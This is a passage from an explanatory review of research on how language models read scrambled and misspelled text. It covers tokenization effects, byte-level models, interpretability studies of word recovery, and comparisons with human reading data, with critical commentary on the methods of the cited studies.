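The model was also less likely to solve a problem it had copied correctly when it had been asked to make the copy. If it had still solved 93% of the problems it copied correctly, those alone would have brought its score to about 77%, but it scored 66%. Perhaps the problems it had copied correctly without being asked were easier, or perhaps it judged some of its incorrect copies to be correct.

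When the prompt didn't mention noise, Llama-3.1-70B made a copy for only 5% of the problems. When told to remove the noise, it still made no copy for 73% of them, and its accuracy rose only from 10% to 16.2%. With one worked example, it always made a copy and solved 50.8%. Testing this model with an instruction but no example would have greatly understated what it could do.

For shuffled words and typos, Zhuo and colleagues compared a prompt that required Qwen3-30B to rewrite the problem with one that forbade it:

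| Altered words | No instruction | Must rewrite | Must not rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% shuffled | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% shuffled | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| 100% shuffled | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| 30% with typos | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| 50% with typos | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
| 70% with typos | 12.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |

Rewriting the text raised scores by 7 to 9 points when up to 70% of the words were shuffled. It made no difference when every word was shuffled, and it seems to have lowered scores when 50% or more of the words were misspelled. A model that restores the text incorrectly may then solve the wrong problem. With 30% of the words shuffled, Qwen3-30B solved 68.8% of the problems even when it was not allowed to rewrite them, so much of its ability to read shuffled text doesn't depend on writing out a restored copy.

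### Whole words in the copy

When Qwen3-30B cleaned text containing invisible characters, it wrote `the` as a single token, even after a worked example in which the clean copy had one letter per token. Zhuo and colleagues had first expected a model to skip each invisible character and copy each letter, as a person might, which would have produced `t`, `h`, `e`. Qwen3-30B must have recovered the word before it began to write it, rather than removing the invisible characters as it wrote.

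This counts against a letter-by-letter rule in the written working, but a model could still apply one internally and write down only the result. Models learn in training to write normal tokens, and Zheng and colleagues found that they do so whatever tokens they receive. The effects of length and variety are better evidence against a fixed internal rule, because a rule that skipped every invisible character should work equally well on long and short problems, and on one kind of invisible character or 256. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model recovers words implicitly and imperfectly, and that the written copy mainly helps it to understand the problem as a whole. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence that models rebuild whole words from single-character tokens.

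### Reading words and answering questions about letters

Models that can read badly damaged words may still fail simple questions about the letters of intact ones. In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma-2-9B correctly spelled out 97.4% of 814 words that its tokenizer keeps whole. Yet it often claimed that a word contained a letter that wasn't there. For some letters, these false claims outnumbered the correct ones by more than ten to one, although the ratio will be high for letters that few words contain. Llama-3.1-8B, asked whether *hello* contains an *a*, went through the five letters, correctly noted that none was an *a*, and then concluded that *a* was the fifth letter. When asked to insert an *a* after every *e* in *intelligence*, GPT-4o wrote *intellaigenca* instead of *intealligeancea*.

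The two abilities require opposite operations. To read *probelm*, a model has to combine fragments into a word, which it can learn from the many misspellings in its training text. To say which letters are in *problem*, it has to recover them from a single token. Hiraoka and Inui found in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* that the representation a model first looks up for a token doesn't fully encode its letters, particularly those after the first. A model may even find it easier to identify the letters of a scrambled word than those of the intact word, because the tokenizer cuts the scrambled word into smaller pieces.

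Splitting words into characters makes ordinary reading harder for a model but helps it answer questions about letters, as we would expect if hidden letters are the problem. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B one token per character, its accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. It also got better at writing phrases to fit an acronym (49.7% to 57.4%) and at choosing the right description of a piece of code (68.6% to 82.9%). But it still miscounted letters in more than a quarter of words, even with every letter given separately, so the tokenizer isn't the only cause. The *hello* example also suggests this, since Llama listed the letters correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion.

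The format of a letter question also affects the score. In one of Chai and colleagues' counting tests, Llama-3-8B scored 0% with no worked examples and 81% with three. Three examples can't teach a model English spelling, so it probably scored 0% because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. Other letter questions were hard even with examples. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the comparison, never scored above 52% at naming a letter by its position from the end of a word.

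These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Researchers have also moved on to more practical tasks. *SubTokenTest* (2026) tests nine advanced models on ten tasks that depend on the characters within tokens, in areas such as navigating maps drawn in text and interpreting tables.

### Models that receive bytes

Another remedy is to drop the tokenizer's vocabulary. Computers store each English letter as one byte, so a byte-level model receives English text letter by letter. This makes the input several times longer, so most recent designs save computation by grouping the bytes into word-like units for the middle layers.

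*Bolmo* (2025) converts an existing model, Olmo 3, to bytes in this way. On CUTE, a benchmark of letter tasks such as inserting a letter into a word, Olmo 3 scored 56.9% and Bolmo 78.6%. But the training text for the conversion included letter tasks like those in CUTE, though with none of the same words. Olmo 3 scored 72.9% when the developers gave it the same extra training but kept its tokenizer. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from the training and a quarter from the switch to bytes.

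Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, suspected that the grouping was holding such models back. They trained small models from scratch on the same English text, then gave each of them extra training on letter tasks, either alone or as 1% of a mix with ordinary text. These are the CUTE scores of four models with 24 layers:

| Design | Letter tasks alone | Letter tasks as 1% of mix | Training speed |
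|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.0 |
| Byte layers interleaved with word layers | 91.8% | 44.3% | 2.0 |
| Mostly word layers, much as in Bolmo | 92.0% | 17.8% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.2 |

The model with bytes in every layer did best, but it took about three times as long to train as the one with ordinary tokens. The design closest to Bolmo did worse than the ordinary-token model when letter tasks were only a small part of the mix, so receiving bytes isn't enough if most of the layers work on whole words.

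Edman and Fraser traced much of the difference to attention. A smaller model in which ten of the twelve layers worked on words scored 0% after training on letter tasks alone. Applying attention to bytes in those ten layers raised accuracy to 64%. Doing the same for the other main part of each layer, which processes every position separately, raised it only to 1.4%. A model apparently needs to move information between individual letters throughout its layers, and grouping them into words early prevents this.

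These experiments used small models, and CUTE tests operations on letters rather than the reading of damaged text. A byte-level model would receive *probelm* as the seven bytes of *problem* with two swapped, a much smaller change than a tokenizer might make. Like a model that receives pixels, it would still have to learn that the two spellings stand for the same word.

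## How a scrambled word is processed inside the model

A Llama model receives *relatinioshp* as several fragments, none of which means anything like *relationship*. The model can often still answer questions about the text, so somewhere in its layers the fragments must come to represent the word. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues looked for where this happens by comparing the model's representations of the scrambled and intact words at each layer.

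The experiments used three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Each of the 7,556 samples, taken from SQuAD passages, contained a long target word, which was scrambled at five evenly spaced ratios from 0 to 1. The share of the other words in the sentence that stayed visible varied in the same five steps, with underscores replacing the hidden words. This gave 25 conditions for each model.

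### A score for recovery

Their measure, SemRecScore (short for semantic reconstruction score), is the cosine similarity between two representations at the same layer:

`SemRecScore = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)`

Here *x* is the representation of the intact word and *y* is that of the scrambled word's last fragment. To get *x · y*, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. The length |*x*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *x*. Two numbers in each list are enough for an example. If *x* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and different values of *y* give these scores:

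| *y* | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 50 ÷ (5 × 10) | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 24 ÷ (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| (5, 0) | 15 ÷ (5 × 5) | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 ÷ (5 × 5) | 0 |

The score depends only on the directions of the two lists, so doubling every number changes nothing. It can range from −1 to 1.

Wang and colleagues checked the score against the model's output. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed when the scrambled word replaced the intact one. This divergence is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ more. For each word, they then compared versions scrambled at two different ratios. They counted the two measures as agreeing if the version with the lower final-layer score also had the larger divergence. The share of pairs that agreed rose with the gap between the two ratios and approached 100% at the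 largest gap.

That result is weaker than it looks. The largest gap has only one pair, ratio 0 against ratio 1. At ratio 0 the method compares the intact word with itself, so the score is 1 and the divergence is 0. Any scrambled version will have a lower score and a higher divergence, whatever SemRecScore measures. Smaller gaps also include one pair of this kind. The last column below gives the share of favourable pairs if all the other pairs were coin tosses:

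| Gap between ratios | Pairs | Pairs with the intact word | Favourable by construction and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A useless score would therefore also produce a rising curve that ends at 100%. The measured rates at the smaller gaps may be well above that curve, which would be evidence that the score is informative. A stricter test would compare different words scrambled at the same ratio and check whether words with higher scores change the output less.

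### Recovery through the layers

In the lookup table, before the first layer, the representation of the scrambled word's last fragment was unrelated to the intact word's, however mild the scramble. The similarity score then rose through the layers, and it rose further for milder scrambles. Wang and colleagues describe recovery at a ratio of 0.25 as near-perfect by the final layer. At a ratio of 1, the final score was only about 0.5, which they describe as lagging by 30%. If the lag is relative to the mildest scrambles, those scored about 0.7 if the 30% means percent, or 0.8 if it means percentage points, so "near-perfect" seems generous.

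Cosine similarity doesn't measure the fraction of meaning two words share, so interpreting the 0.5 requires a baseline that is missing here: the score of an unrelated word, for example *temperature* in place of *relatinioshp*. Two random lists of several thousand numbers would score close to 0, which would make 0.5 a strong resemblance. But inside a language model, the representations of unrelated words can also be quite similar, especially when the words occupy the same place in the same sentence. If unrelated words scored 0 in the final layer, 0.5 would be halfway from the baseline to 1, but if they scored 0.4, it would be only a sixth of the way. The scrambled word's low score at the start can't serve as the baseline, because the score of unrelated words may also rise from layer to layer.

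Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used a test with a much clearer baseline in *From Tokens to Words*. They took words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole and split them into two to five pieces, so that *cats* might become `ca` + `ts`. At each layer, they found the vocabulary entry whose initial representation was closest to the last piece's representation at that layer. They counted the word as recovered only if that entry, out of some 32,000, was the original word, so a chance match is very unlikely.

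From layer 8 of 32, the model recovered many of the split words, and recovery peaked at over 80% around layer 15. A second test used misspelled words, each with two adjacent letters swapped, one letter deleted or one letter added. *Develpoment*, for instance, reaches the model as `de` + `vel` + `p` + `oment`. The model recovered about 40% of the misspelled words at the best layer. It recovered 93.2% of the split words and 66% of the misspelled ones in at least one layer.

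Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of wrong letters from the effect of unfamiliar tokens. Most of the failures come from the wrong letters. This agrees with the maths scores, which fell little for capable models when words were split but otherwise unchanged. These typos are milder than most of the scrambles in Wang and colleagues' experiment, yet a third of the misspelled words never came closest to the right entry. Average similarity can therefore be high even when many individual words fail.

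In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for heavily scrambled words levelled off and then fell slightly in the last two layers, while in the smaller models it kept rising. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models reinterpret such words as unrelated to the original.

A more ordinary explanation for a late fall in SemRecScore is that the last layers have to turn a representation of the current word into a prediction of the next token. Kaplan and colleagues also found a decline after the middle layers, even for correctly spelled words that they had merely split, and they attribute it to this shift. They compared each layer with a fixed vocabulary entry, so a late decline was to be expected. SemRecScore compares the scrambled and intact words at the same layer, where both representations are turning into predictions, so a late fall would mean that the model predicts different continuations.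 It might predict *with* after *relationship* and another misspelling after *relatinioshp*, even if it had recovered the word. Listing the model's most likely next tokens in both cases would help decide between the two explanations.

### Similarity between whole texts

Yu and colleagues had already looked inside Llama-3.1-8B with a coarser method in their TypoBench study. At each layer, they averaged the representations of all the tokens in a text and measured the cosine similarity between the averages for the clean and altered versions. On SQuAD, reversing the letters of each word gave the lowest similarity and the lowest accuracy, 22%. Changing only the order of the sentences gave high similarity and accuracies between 71.6% and 74.4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the meaning preserved in these layers is crucial to the model's performance.

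However, an average ignores order. A text with its sentences rearranged has almost the same tokens as the original, so before the first layer its average is almost identical to the original's, even if the new order makes no sense. Reversing letters changes nearly every token. Similarity and accuracy might be correlated here simply because both fall when more tokens change.

Another of their measurements suggests how the link can fail. They gave clean and altered maths problems to a separate OpenAI model that converts a whole text into one list of numbers. By this measure, problems with shuffled words were closer to the originals (0.930) than problems with shuffled inner letters (0.891). But Llama-3.1-8B solved only 25% of the problems with shuffled words and 59.5% of those with shuffled inner letters. Overall similarity does not reflect the kind of damage that matters in a maths problem,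 such as a number attached to the wrong person.

Yu and colleagues also report that each model has its own "cognitive pattern". They listed Llama's similarities for every alteration and layer, once for SQuAD and once for BoolQ, and the two lists had a cosine similarity of 0.9994. But lists of positive numbers of similar size nearly always score high on this measure. For example, (0.9, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9, 0.8) score 0.96 even though the numbers are in a different order. Both of Llama's lists also cover the same kinds of alteration. To show that the pattern is specific to each model, they would need to calculate the same figure for two different models, but they compare models only by how their charts look.

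### Why context made so little difference

Hiding the rest of the sentence barely changed SemRecScore. At a ratio of 0.25, the curves for the five levels of context were almost identical, apart from a slight drop when every other word was hidden. The curves for the 3-billion-parameter model were also nearly identical at a ratio of 1, where context should help most. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models rely on the form of the word and, unlike people, don't turn to context when the form is badly damaged.

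In a Llama model, though, no position can use information from later ones. In the sample sentence about a football club's "good relatinioshp with the dictator", nothing from *with the dictator* onwards can affect the representation of *relatinioshp*, so hiding those words doesn't test whether context matters. BERT is better able to use such clues because it also uses the words after a blank. Hiding everything before the word also made little difference, so this limitation doesn't fully explain the result, but the conclusion applies only to preceding context.

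SemRecScore also stops at the last fragment of the word. The model could combine the scrambled word with *the dictator* at a later position and recover the right meaning, which the score wouldn't detect. A human reader can likewise read the next few words and then return to a difficult one.

Few long words have anagrams, so the model rarely needs context to rule out other words. A fairer test would use short words such as *form* and *from* and put the decisive clue before the scrambled word.

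For ordinary words, the finding has independent support. Kaplan and colleagues normally gave their model the 100 tokens before each word. When they left those tokens out, recovery rates were slightly lower but followed the same pattern across the layers. Preceding context seems to help a little with both split and misspelled words, but recovery mostly does not depend on it.

### Attention to the word's own fragments

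To find out how models use the form of a word, Wang and colleagues measured the attention from a word's last fragment to all of the word's fragments, including itself. They added this up over all the attention heads in each layer. The total was higher for more heavily scrambled words at every layer and in all three models. They read this as a sign that models attend more to the form of a word when it is harder to reconstruct.

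But a scrambled word also has more tokens, and the measure is a sum over tokens. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over every token available to it. If *relationship* is the 20th token of a passage, it receives 1/20 of the attention from its own position, or 0.05. If *relatinioshp* takes up four tokens, the last is the 23rd, and the four together receive 4/23 of the attention from that position, or 0.17. The total more than triples, even though the head's attention doesn't depend on the form of words. Heavier scrambling probably also leaves fewer long familiar pieces, which would produce more tokens and raise the total further.

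The control is an unscrambled word split into the same number of tokens, such as `relat` + `ions` + `hi` + `p`. If the total is just as high for this word, the cause is splitting rather than scrambling. Wang and colleagues didn't include such words.

Kaplan and colleagues compared attention while keeping the number of tokens equal. They measured attention from the second token to the first in 5,571 correctly spelled two-token words, and from single-token words to the token just before them, which belongs to another word. Attention to the preceding token was higher for the two-token words in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), lower in every layer from 3 to 17, and mixed in the later layers. So the model seems to collect information from a word's earlier tokens almost at once and then make little use of them. This makes it doubtful that the higher totals for scrambled words in all layers reflect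 continuous work on the word's form, although scrambled words could require more of that work than correctly spelled ones.

Wang and colleagues also identified attention heads that they call form-sensitive. In the smallest model, heads 14, 24 and 25 of the final layer attended to the word at every scramble ratio. Heads 2 and 3 of the lowest layer did so only when the word was scrambled, so scrambling seems to activate them.

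A head that always attends to the previous token would produce the same result. In *its good relationship*, the token before the intact word is `good`, which isn't part of the target and doesn't count toward the head's score. When the word is scrambled to *relatinioshp*, the token before its last fragment might be `osh`, which does count. The score then jumps from nearly zero to nearly the maximum, although the head is still just attending to the previous token. An intact word has only one token, so a head that scores high on it is just attending to its own position.

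They attribute a repeated rise and fall in attention across the middle layers mainly to heads 12 and 26. But a head's number only identifies it within its layer. Head 12 in one layer and head 12 in the next have separately learned weights and may have nothing in common, so the rise and fall can't come from a single component.

In the largest model, attention to the word's own fragments stayed low for much of the second half and rose sharply at the very end, but the recovery score didn't rise with it. Evidently, this attention isn't enough to improve recovery. Researchers have to interfere with the model to find out whether this attention is necessary.

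### Where the fragments become a word

The standard method is ablation, which means switching off part of a model and measuring what it can no longer do. Kaplan and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every position separately and adds an update to each token's representation. They found that for misspelled words, an update often matched the intended word a few layers before the full representation did. An update matched the intended word in at least one layer for 70% of the words. This suggests that attention first gathers the fragments at the last position, and the feed-forward networks then supply the intended word.

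To test this, they split words such as *eating* into `eat` + `ing` and removed the updates that matched the whole word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had almost no effect. The method itself partly explains the drop, because they removed the updates that point towards the word and then measured whether the representation pointed towards it.

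A second experiment avoids this problem by testing whether the model can use the word. The model had to name the capitals of countries, with each country's name split into two tokens. It gave the right capital for 95% of unsplit names and 88% of split ones. Removing random updates reduced accuracy to 74%, but removing the updates that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model evidently needs the matching updates to use the name, not just to form a representation that resembles it. Because the names were spelled correctly, the experiment shows how a model puts a split word together, and the same mechanism is only a likely explanation for how it handles scrambled words.

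Other evidence supports measuring at the last fragment, as SemRecScore does. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by recombining the tokens of 10,000 real words, keeping word-final tokens at the end. A simple classifier given the last token's representation told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Given the second-to-last token of longer words, when the word was still incomplete, it reached only 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

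For some words, the model apparently has no stored form to recover. The same researchers took words that the tokenizer normally splits, copied the last token's representation into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. For 22.6% of the words, the model failed whichever layer the representation came from. Experiments like Wang and colleagues' leave out these harder cases because they use only words common enough to have their own token.

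A model probably doesn't recognise *relatinioshp* by checking its letters against a stored spelling. Hiraoka and Inui trained small classifiers to name each letter of a token from the representation the model first looks up. For three of the four models, the classifiers got the first letter right more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell steadily for later letters. When the models were spelling words out, the classifiers became reliable for later letters only after their accuracy rose sharply partway through the layers, about 45% of the way up in Llama-3-8B. Spelling is the reverse of assembling a word from fragments, and the models differ, so the layers can't be matched exactly. But a model that has to work out the spelling of *relationship* in its middle layers is unlikely to start with a complete list of letters to compare. It could more easily learn from misspellings in the training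 text which fragments go with which word.

### Switching off neurons and heads

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) combined ablation with the split-word control. They gave ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, in this case *cygnet*. They used only definitions that the model answered correctly without typos. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most influential word, producing "a youneg swan". A third version kept *young* unchanged but split it into as many tokens as *youneg*.

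They looked for neurons that respond to the typo itself. A neuron here is a single number inside a feed-forward network, and each one received a score:

`typo score = activity on misspelled text − larger of (activity on clean text, activity on split text)`

Suppose a neuron's average activity is 0.1 on clean text, 0.6 on split text and 0.7 on misspelled text. A comparison with clean text alone would give it a score of 0.6 and make it look like a typo detector. The formula gives it 0.1, because it responds mostly to splitting. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores counted as typo neurons. Many were in the first fifth of the layers in the Gemma models, and in the last fifth in the Llama and Qwen models. All the models also had many in the layers between.

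Tsuji and colleagues then set the typo neurons to zero. Clean accuracy starts at 100% because of how they chose the definitions:

| Model | Misspelled, nothing off | Clean, neurons off | Misspelled, neurons off | Points lost, clean | Points lost, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 84% | 73% | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 96% | 91% | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 73% | 46% | 27 | 23 |
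| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 83% | 80% | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92% | 84% | 71% | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 93% | 85% | 7 | 11 |

Switching off as many random neurons usually lowered scores by a few points at most, so the typo neurons clearly matter. But if they repaired typos, switching them off should lower scores more on misspelled text than on clean text. That happened in only three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family, though retention also fell in Llama 3.2 1B, from 69% to 63%. Tsuji and colleagues accept that these neurons probably also help process grammar or word structure in general. Their method also can't distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo disturbs. In the two larger Gemma models, typo neurons in the earliest layers were more common when the model got the answer wrong.

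They also conclude that the middle layers use the wider context to repair typos, which seems to conflict with the tiny effect of context on SemRecScore. But they inferred this from earlier accounts of what early, middle and late layers do, and didn't vary the amount of context. Their task is also different, because the model has to combine the words of a short definition to find the answer, with or without a typo, and the misspelled word is only one of the clues.

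Tsuji and colleagues measured how evenly each attention head spreads its attention over the text, and compared misspelled text with the clean and split versions. The biggest changes were towards more even attention, about ten times as large as the biggest changes in the other direction. The researchers take this to mean that heads handle typos by drawing widely on the context. The result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured only the attention within the scrambled word, but it doesn't support the idea that special heads narrow their focus to the damaged word.

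Switching heads off gave erratic results. Zeroing the 1.5% of heads that changed most reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on clean text to 46%, while zeroing random heads lowered it by only three points. In Gemma 2 27B, zeroing random heads did more damage, leaving clean accuracy at 35%, compared with 69% for the selected heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was about 10% either way. A few heads are probably essential to everything a model does, and a single random draw may or may not include them. The experiment would need many random draws and a gentler intervention than setting attention to zero, such as replacing a head's output with its usual average.

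Researchers could test the form-sensitive heads the same way. They would replace the output of heads 2 and 3 in the lowest layer of the smallest Llama model with its average, then measure accuracy on scrambled words, intact words split into the same number of tokens, and normal text. If the heads process scrambled letters, accuracy should fall most on scrambled words. If it falls equally on scrambled and split words, that would mean the heads join fragments regardless of letter order.

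## Whether models read scrambled text as people do

Finding the heads that process scrambled letters would help explain how a model reads *relatinioshp*, but not whether people read it the same way. A model could match human readers in several respects, listed here from the weakest evidence of likeness to the strongest:

- accuracy: the model and people get about the same share of items right
- order of difficulty: the items that are hardest for people are also hardest for the model
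- graded cost: each further step of scrambling sets both back by a similar amount
- interactions: word frequency, word length and context change the cost of scrambling in the same way for both
- response to interference: disturbing one part of the model causes the same errors as disturbing the matching part of the human reading system

A calculator and a child can both get ten sums out of ten, so similar accuracy alone proves little.

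### The case for likeness

Yu and colleagues point to three resemblances between models and human readers: stronger models lose less of their score, moving outer letters does more harm than moving inner ones, and scrambled text takes more tokens and time to process. One diagram in their paper shows human accuracy on BoolQ beside that of two models, but the section on the experimental set-up doesn't mention any human participants.

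Scrambled text impairs stronger models less than weaker ones. This would resemble human reading only if scrambling also impaired better human readers less than weaker ones. Rayner's participants were all university students, so his experiment can't show whether it does.

Yu and colleagues also found that accuracy generally fell as they altered more inner letters per word, from one to four, and they describe this as human-like. But almost any system that uses letters will do worse as more of them are wrong, so a useful comparison with people has to look at how steeply accuracy falls. Each extra inserted letter lowered accuracy by about 10.9 points on average for Llama-3.1-8B and about 1.2 for GPT-4o. The two models therefore can't both match people, and there is no human figure to compare them with.

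The evidence on outer letters is somewhat better, because Cao and colleagues' results fit the reading speeds Rayner reported. However, people don't favour the outer letters in every task.

### The case against

GPT-4 could already answer questions about fully shuffled news sentences in 2023. If people can't read such text, then GPT-4's accuracy differs from theirs, at least on severely scrambled text. Their accuracy could still be similar on milder scrambles.

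Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe a similar excess of ability on ordinary text. Researchers often compare the time people spend on a word with its surprisal:

`surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)`

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to read predictable words faster. In earlier studies, the surprisals of models that predicted the next word better also fitted human reading times better, but this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onwards.

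Oh and Linzen blame the models' memory. Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by age 12. A model can also retrieve an exact word from thousands of words earlier. In several studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to human reading times. This evidence concerns intact text, but it suggests that a stronger model's resistance to scrambling could mean it reads less like a person.

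Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' abilities come from data and statistics and differ from human cognition. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4o scored slightly higher on scrambled BoolQ passages than on clean ones. Those gains may be luck, and people can also score slightly higher on altered text. In Hahn and Bisk's *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019), sixteen people who read newspaper texts containing errors answered 72% of the questions correctly. Other readers had scored 70% on clean versions of the same texts in an earlier experiment. This small difference is not a good reason to conclude that errors help people read.

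### Can extra tokens stand for reading time?

A tokenizer can split a scrambled word into extra tokens, which can make the word look harder even for a model that has learned no English. Suppose an untrained model gives each of 50,000 tokens about the same probability. Each token then has a surprisal of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If *relationship* is one token and *relatinioshp* is four, their surprisals are about 1.3 and 5.2 bits per letter, so the scrambled word appears four times as hard.

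*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found this effect in practice. It compared real words with strings of consonants that couldn't be English words, and measured how much higher a small model's loss was on the strings. In that model, Pythia-160m, the gap grew during training when token counts were controlled for. It rose from 1.48 to 1.85 bits per byte after a statistical adjustment, and from 2.93 to 3.80 among strings with matching token counts. Without these controls, the gap shrank from 5.88 to 4.38, which would suggest that learning English made the model less sensitive to the difference between words and gibberish. Neither of the controlled gaps started near zero, so only their growth is good evidence of learning.

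The tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers are a better candidate for a counterpart to human reading time. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, compared them with human response times on Italian pseudowords, which are invented strings that could pass for words. In one experiment, 60 people saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. In the other, another 60 people saw a pseudoword and chose between two real words. Each experiment had 50 items.

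Chen and colleagues calculated eight correlations between people's response times and the number of tokens written by two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Only one, 0.28 for o4-mini, was statistically reliable. If there were no relationship, eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. In the second experiment, o4-mini also wrote more about items on which people's answers were more evenly split, but DeepSeek-R1 didn't. With only 50 items, a weak relationship would be easy to miss, and choosing a meaning for an invented word is a different task from reading a scrambled one. Still, a tester can't assume that more tokens indicate the kind of difficulty that slows people down.

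### Word form and context

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei and colleagues conclude that people shift between the form of a word and its context as the scrambling gets worse, while models keep relying on form. They base the claim about people on earlier papers, some of which don't support it. For example, they cite Rayner's 2006 paper for the idea that the prefrontal cortex helps readers infer badly scrambled words from context, but that experiment recorded eye movements, not brain activity. They also point out that "The nurse gave the patient a..." makes readers expect a word like *medicine*. This shows that people use context, but not that they use it more when a word is badly scrambled.

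To find out, researchers would have to measure how much context helps at each scramble ratio:

`context benefit = accuracy with a helpful context − accuracy with a neutral context`

If people rely more on context as words become more scrambled, the benefit of context should grow with the scramble ratio. Wei and colleagues measured how models represent a scrambled word, not whether they understood it. Models can use context in their answers, as when GPT-4o restored a shuffled *assumption* as *misconception*. The study therefore compares people's behaviour with models' internal states, and it does so on different items.

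Hahn and Bisk's experiment is a fairer comparison, because people and a model received the same texts. The twenty newspaper texts had errors in 10% or 50% of their words. The errors were either swaps of neighbouring letters (*innocetn*) or misspellings that people make (*inocent*). Readers spent an average of 265 milliseconds on a word with an error when they first reached it, compared with 243 on a correct word. They looked at more words in the texts with swapped letters than in those with misspellings.

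People also read the correct words more slowly when half of the other words contained errors. One explanation is that damaged words make it harder to predict what comes next, which would mean people were using context. Another is that people read more carefully when a text is full of mistakes.

The model was a small network that predicts text one character at a time, so no tokenizer could affect the results. It accounted for the effects of both the type and the number of errors. Swapped letters produce unlikely sequences, such as the *tn* in *innocetn*, and a text with many errors gives the network less reliable information for predicting the next character. Damaged context therefore makes words harder for at least one language model, as it apparently does for people. This is some evidence that difficulty varies by degree in both, and that context plays a similar role. But the network is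 far simpler than a current chatbot, and it could match the direction of both effects even if the individual words that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

### Image networks and form priming

Yin, Biscione and Bowers (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account*, made a more detailed comparison with human data. They used results from the Form Priming Project, a masked priming study with more than 900 people, 420 six-letter words and 28 types of prime. These are the average savings in response time for some of them, compared with an unrelated string of letters:

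| Prime for DESIGN | Change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| *design* | None | 42.7 ms |
| *desing* | Last two letters swapped | 32.5 ms |
| *desgin* | Two neighbouring inner letters swapped | 31.4 ms |
| *desigj* | Last letter replaced | 29.5 ms |
| *pesign* | First letter replaced | 29.2 ms |
| *edsign* | First two letters swapped | 29.0 ms |
| *desihn* | One inner letter replaced | 22.7 ms |
| *dgsien* | Two distant inner letters swapped | 9.9 ms |
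| *dngise* | All letters after the first reversed | 2.9 ms |

*Dgsien* has all the letters of *design*, with the first and last in place, but it saved less than a third as much time as *desgin*. Replacing an inner letter also did more harm than replacing the first or last. A model that gives extra weight to outer letters is therefore similar to people reading sentences, but not to people doing this task.

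Yin and colleagues tested eleven networks trained to recognise images of 1,000 words in varying fonts, sizes and positions. Seven were convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, and four were vision transformers, which use attention to relate patches of the image. For each prime, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the network's representations of the prime and the word, just before the final layer. They then checked whether ranking the 28 prime types by similarity gave the same order as in people.

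Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The convolutional networks scored between 0.49 and 0.71, and the vision transformers between 0.25 and 0.38. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.71 means that the network and people agree on the order of about 85% of pairs of prime types, while 0.25 means about 63%. The networks differed this much in how closely they matched people even though all eleven recognised at least 98% of the words in a separate set of images.

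The convolutional networks did about as well as psychological models designed for this kind of data, and often better. Comparing the pixels of the two images directly gave no significant correlation with the human results, so image overlap alone doesn't explain the networks' success. Convolutional networks trained only on photographs did much worse, so learning English words mattered. Like people, most of the networks gave little extra weight to outer letters. The convolutional networks failed most clearly on primes containing half a word, such as *des*, which helped people much more than the networks predicted.

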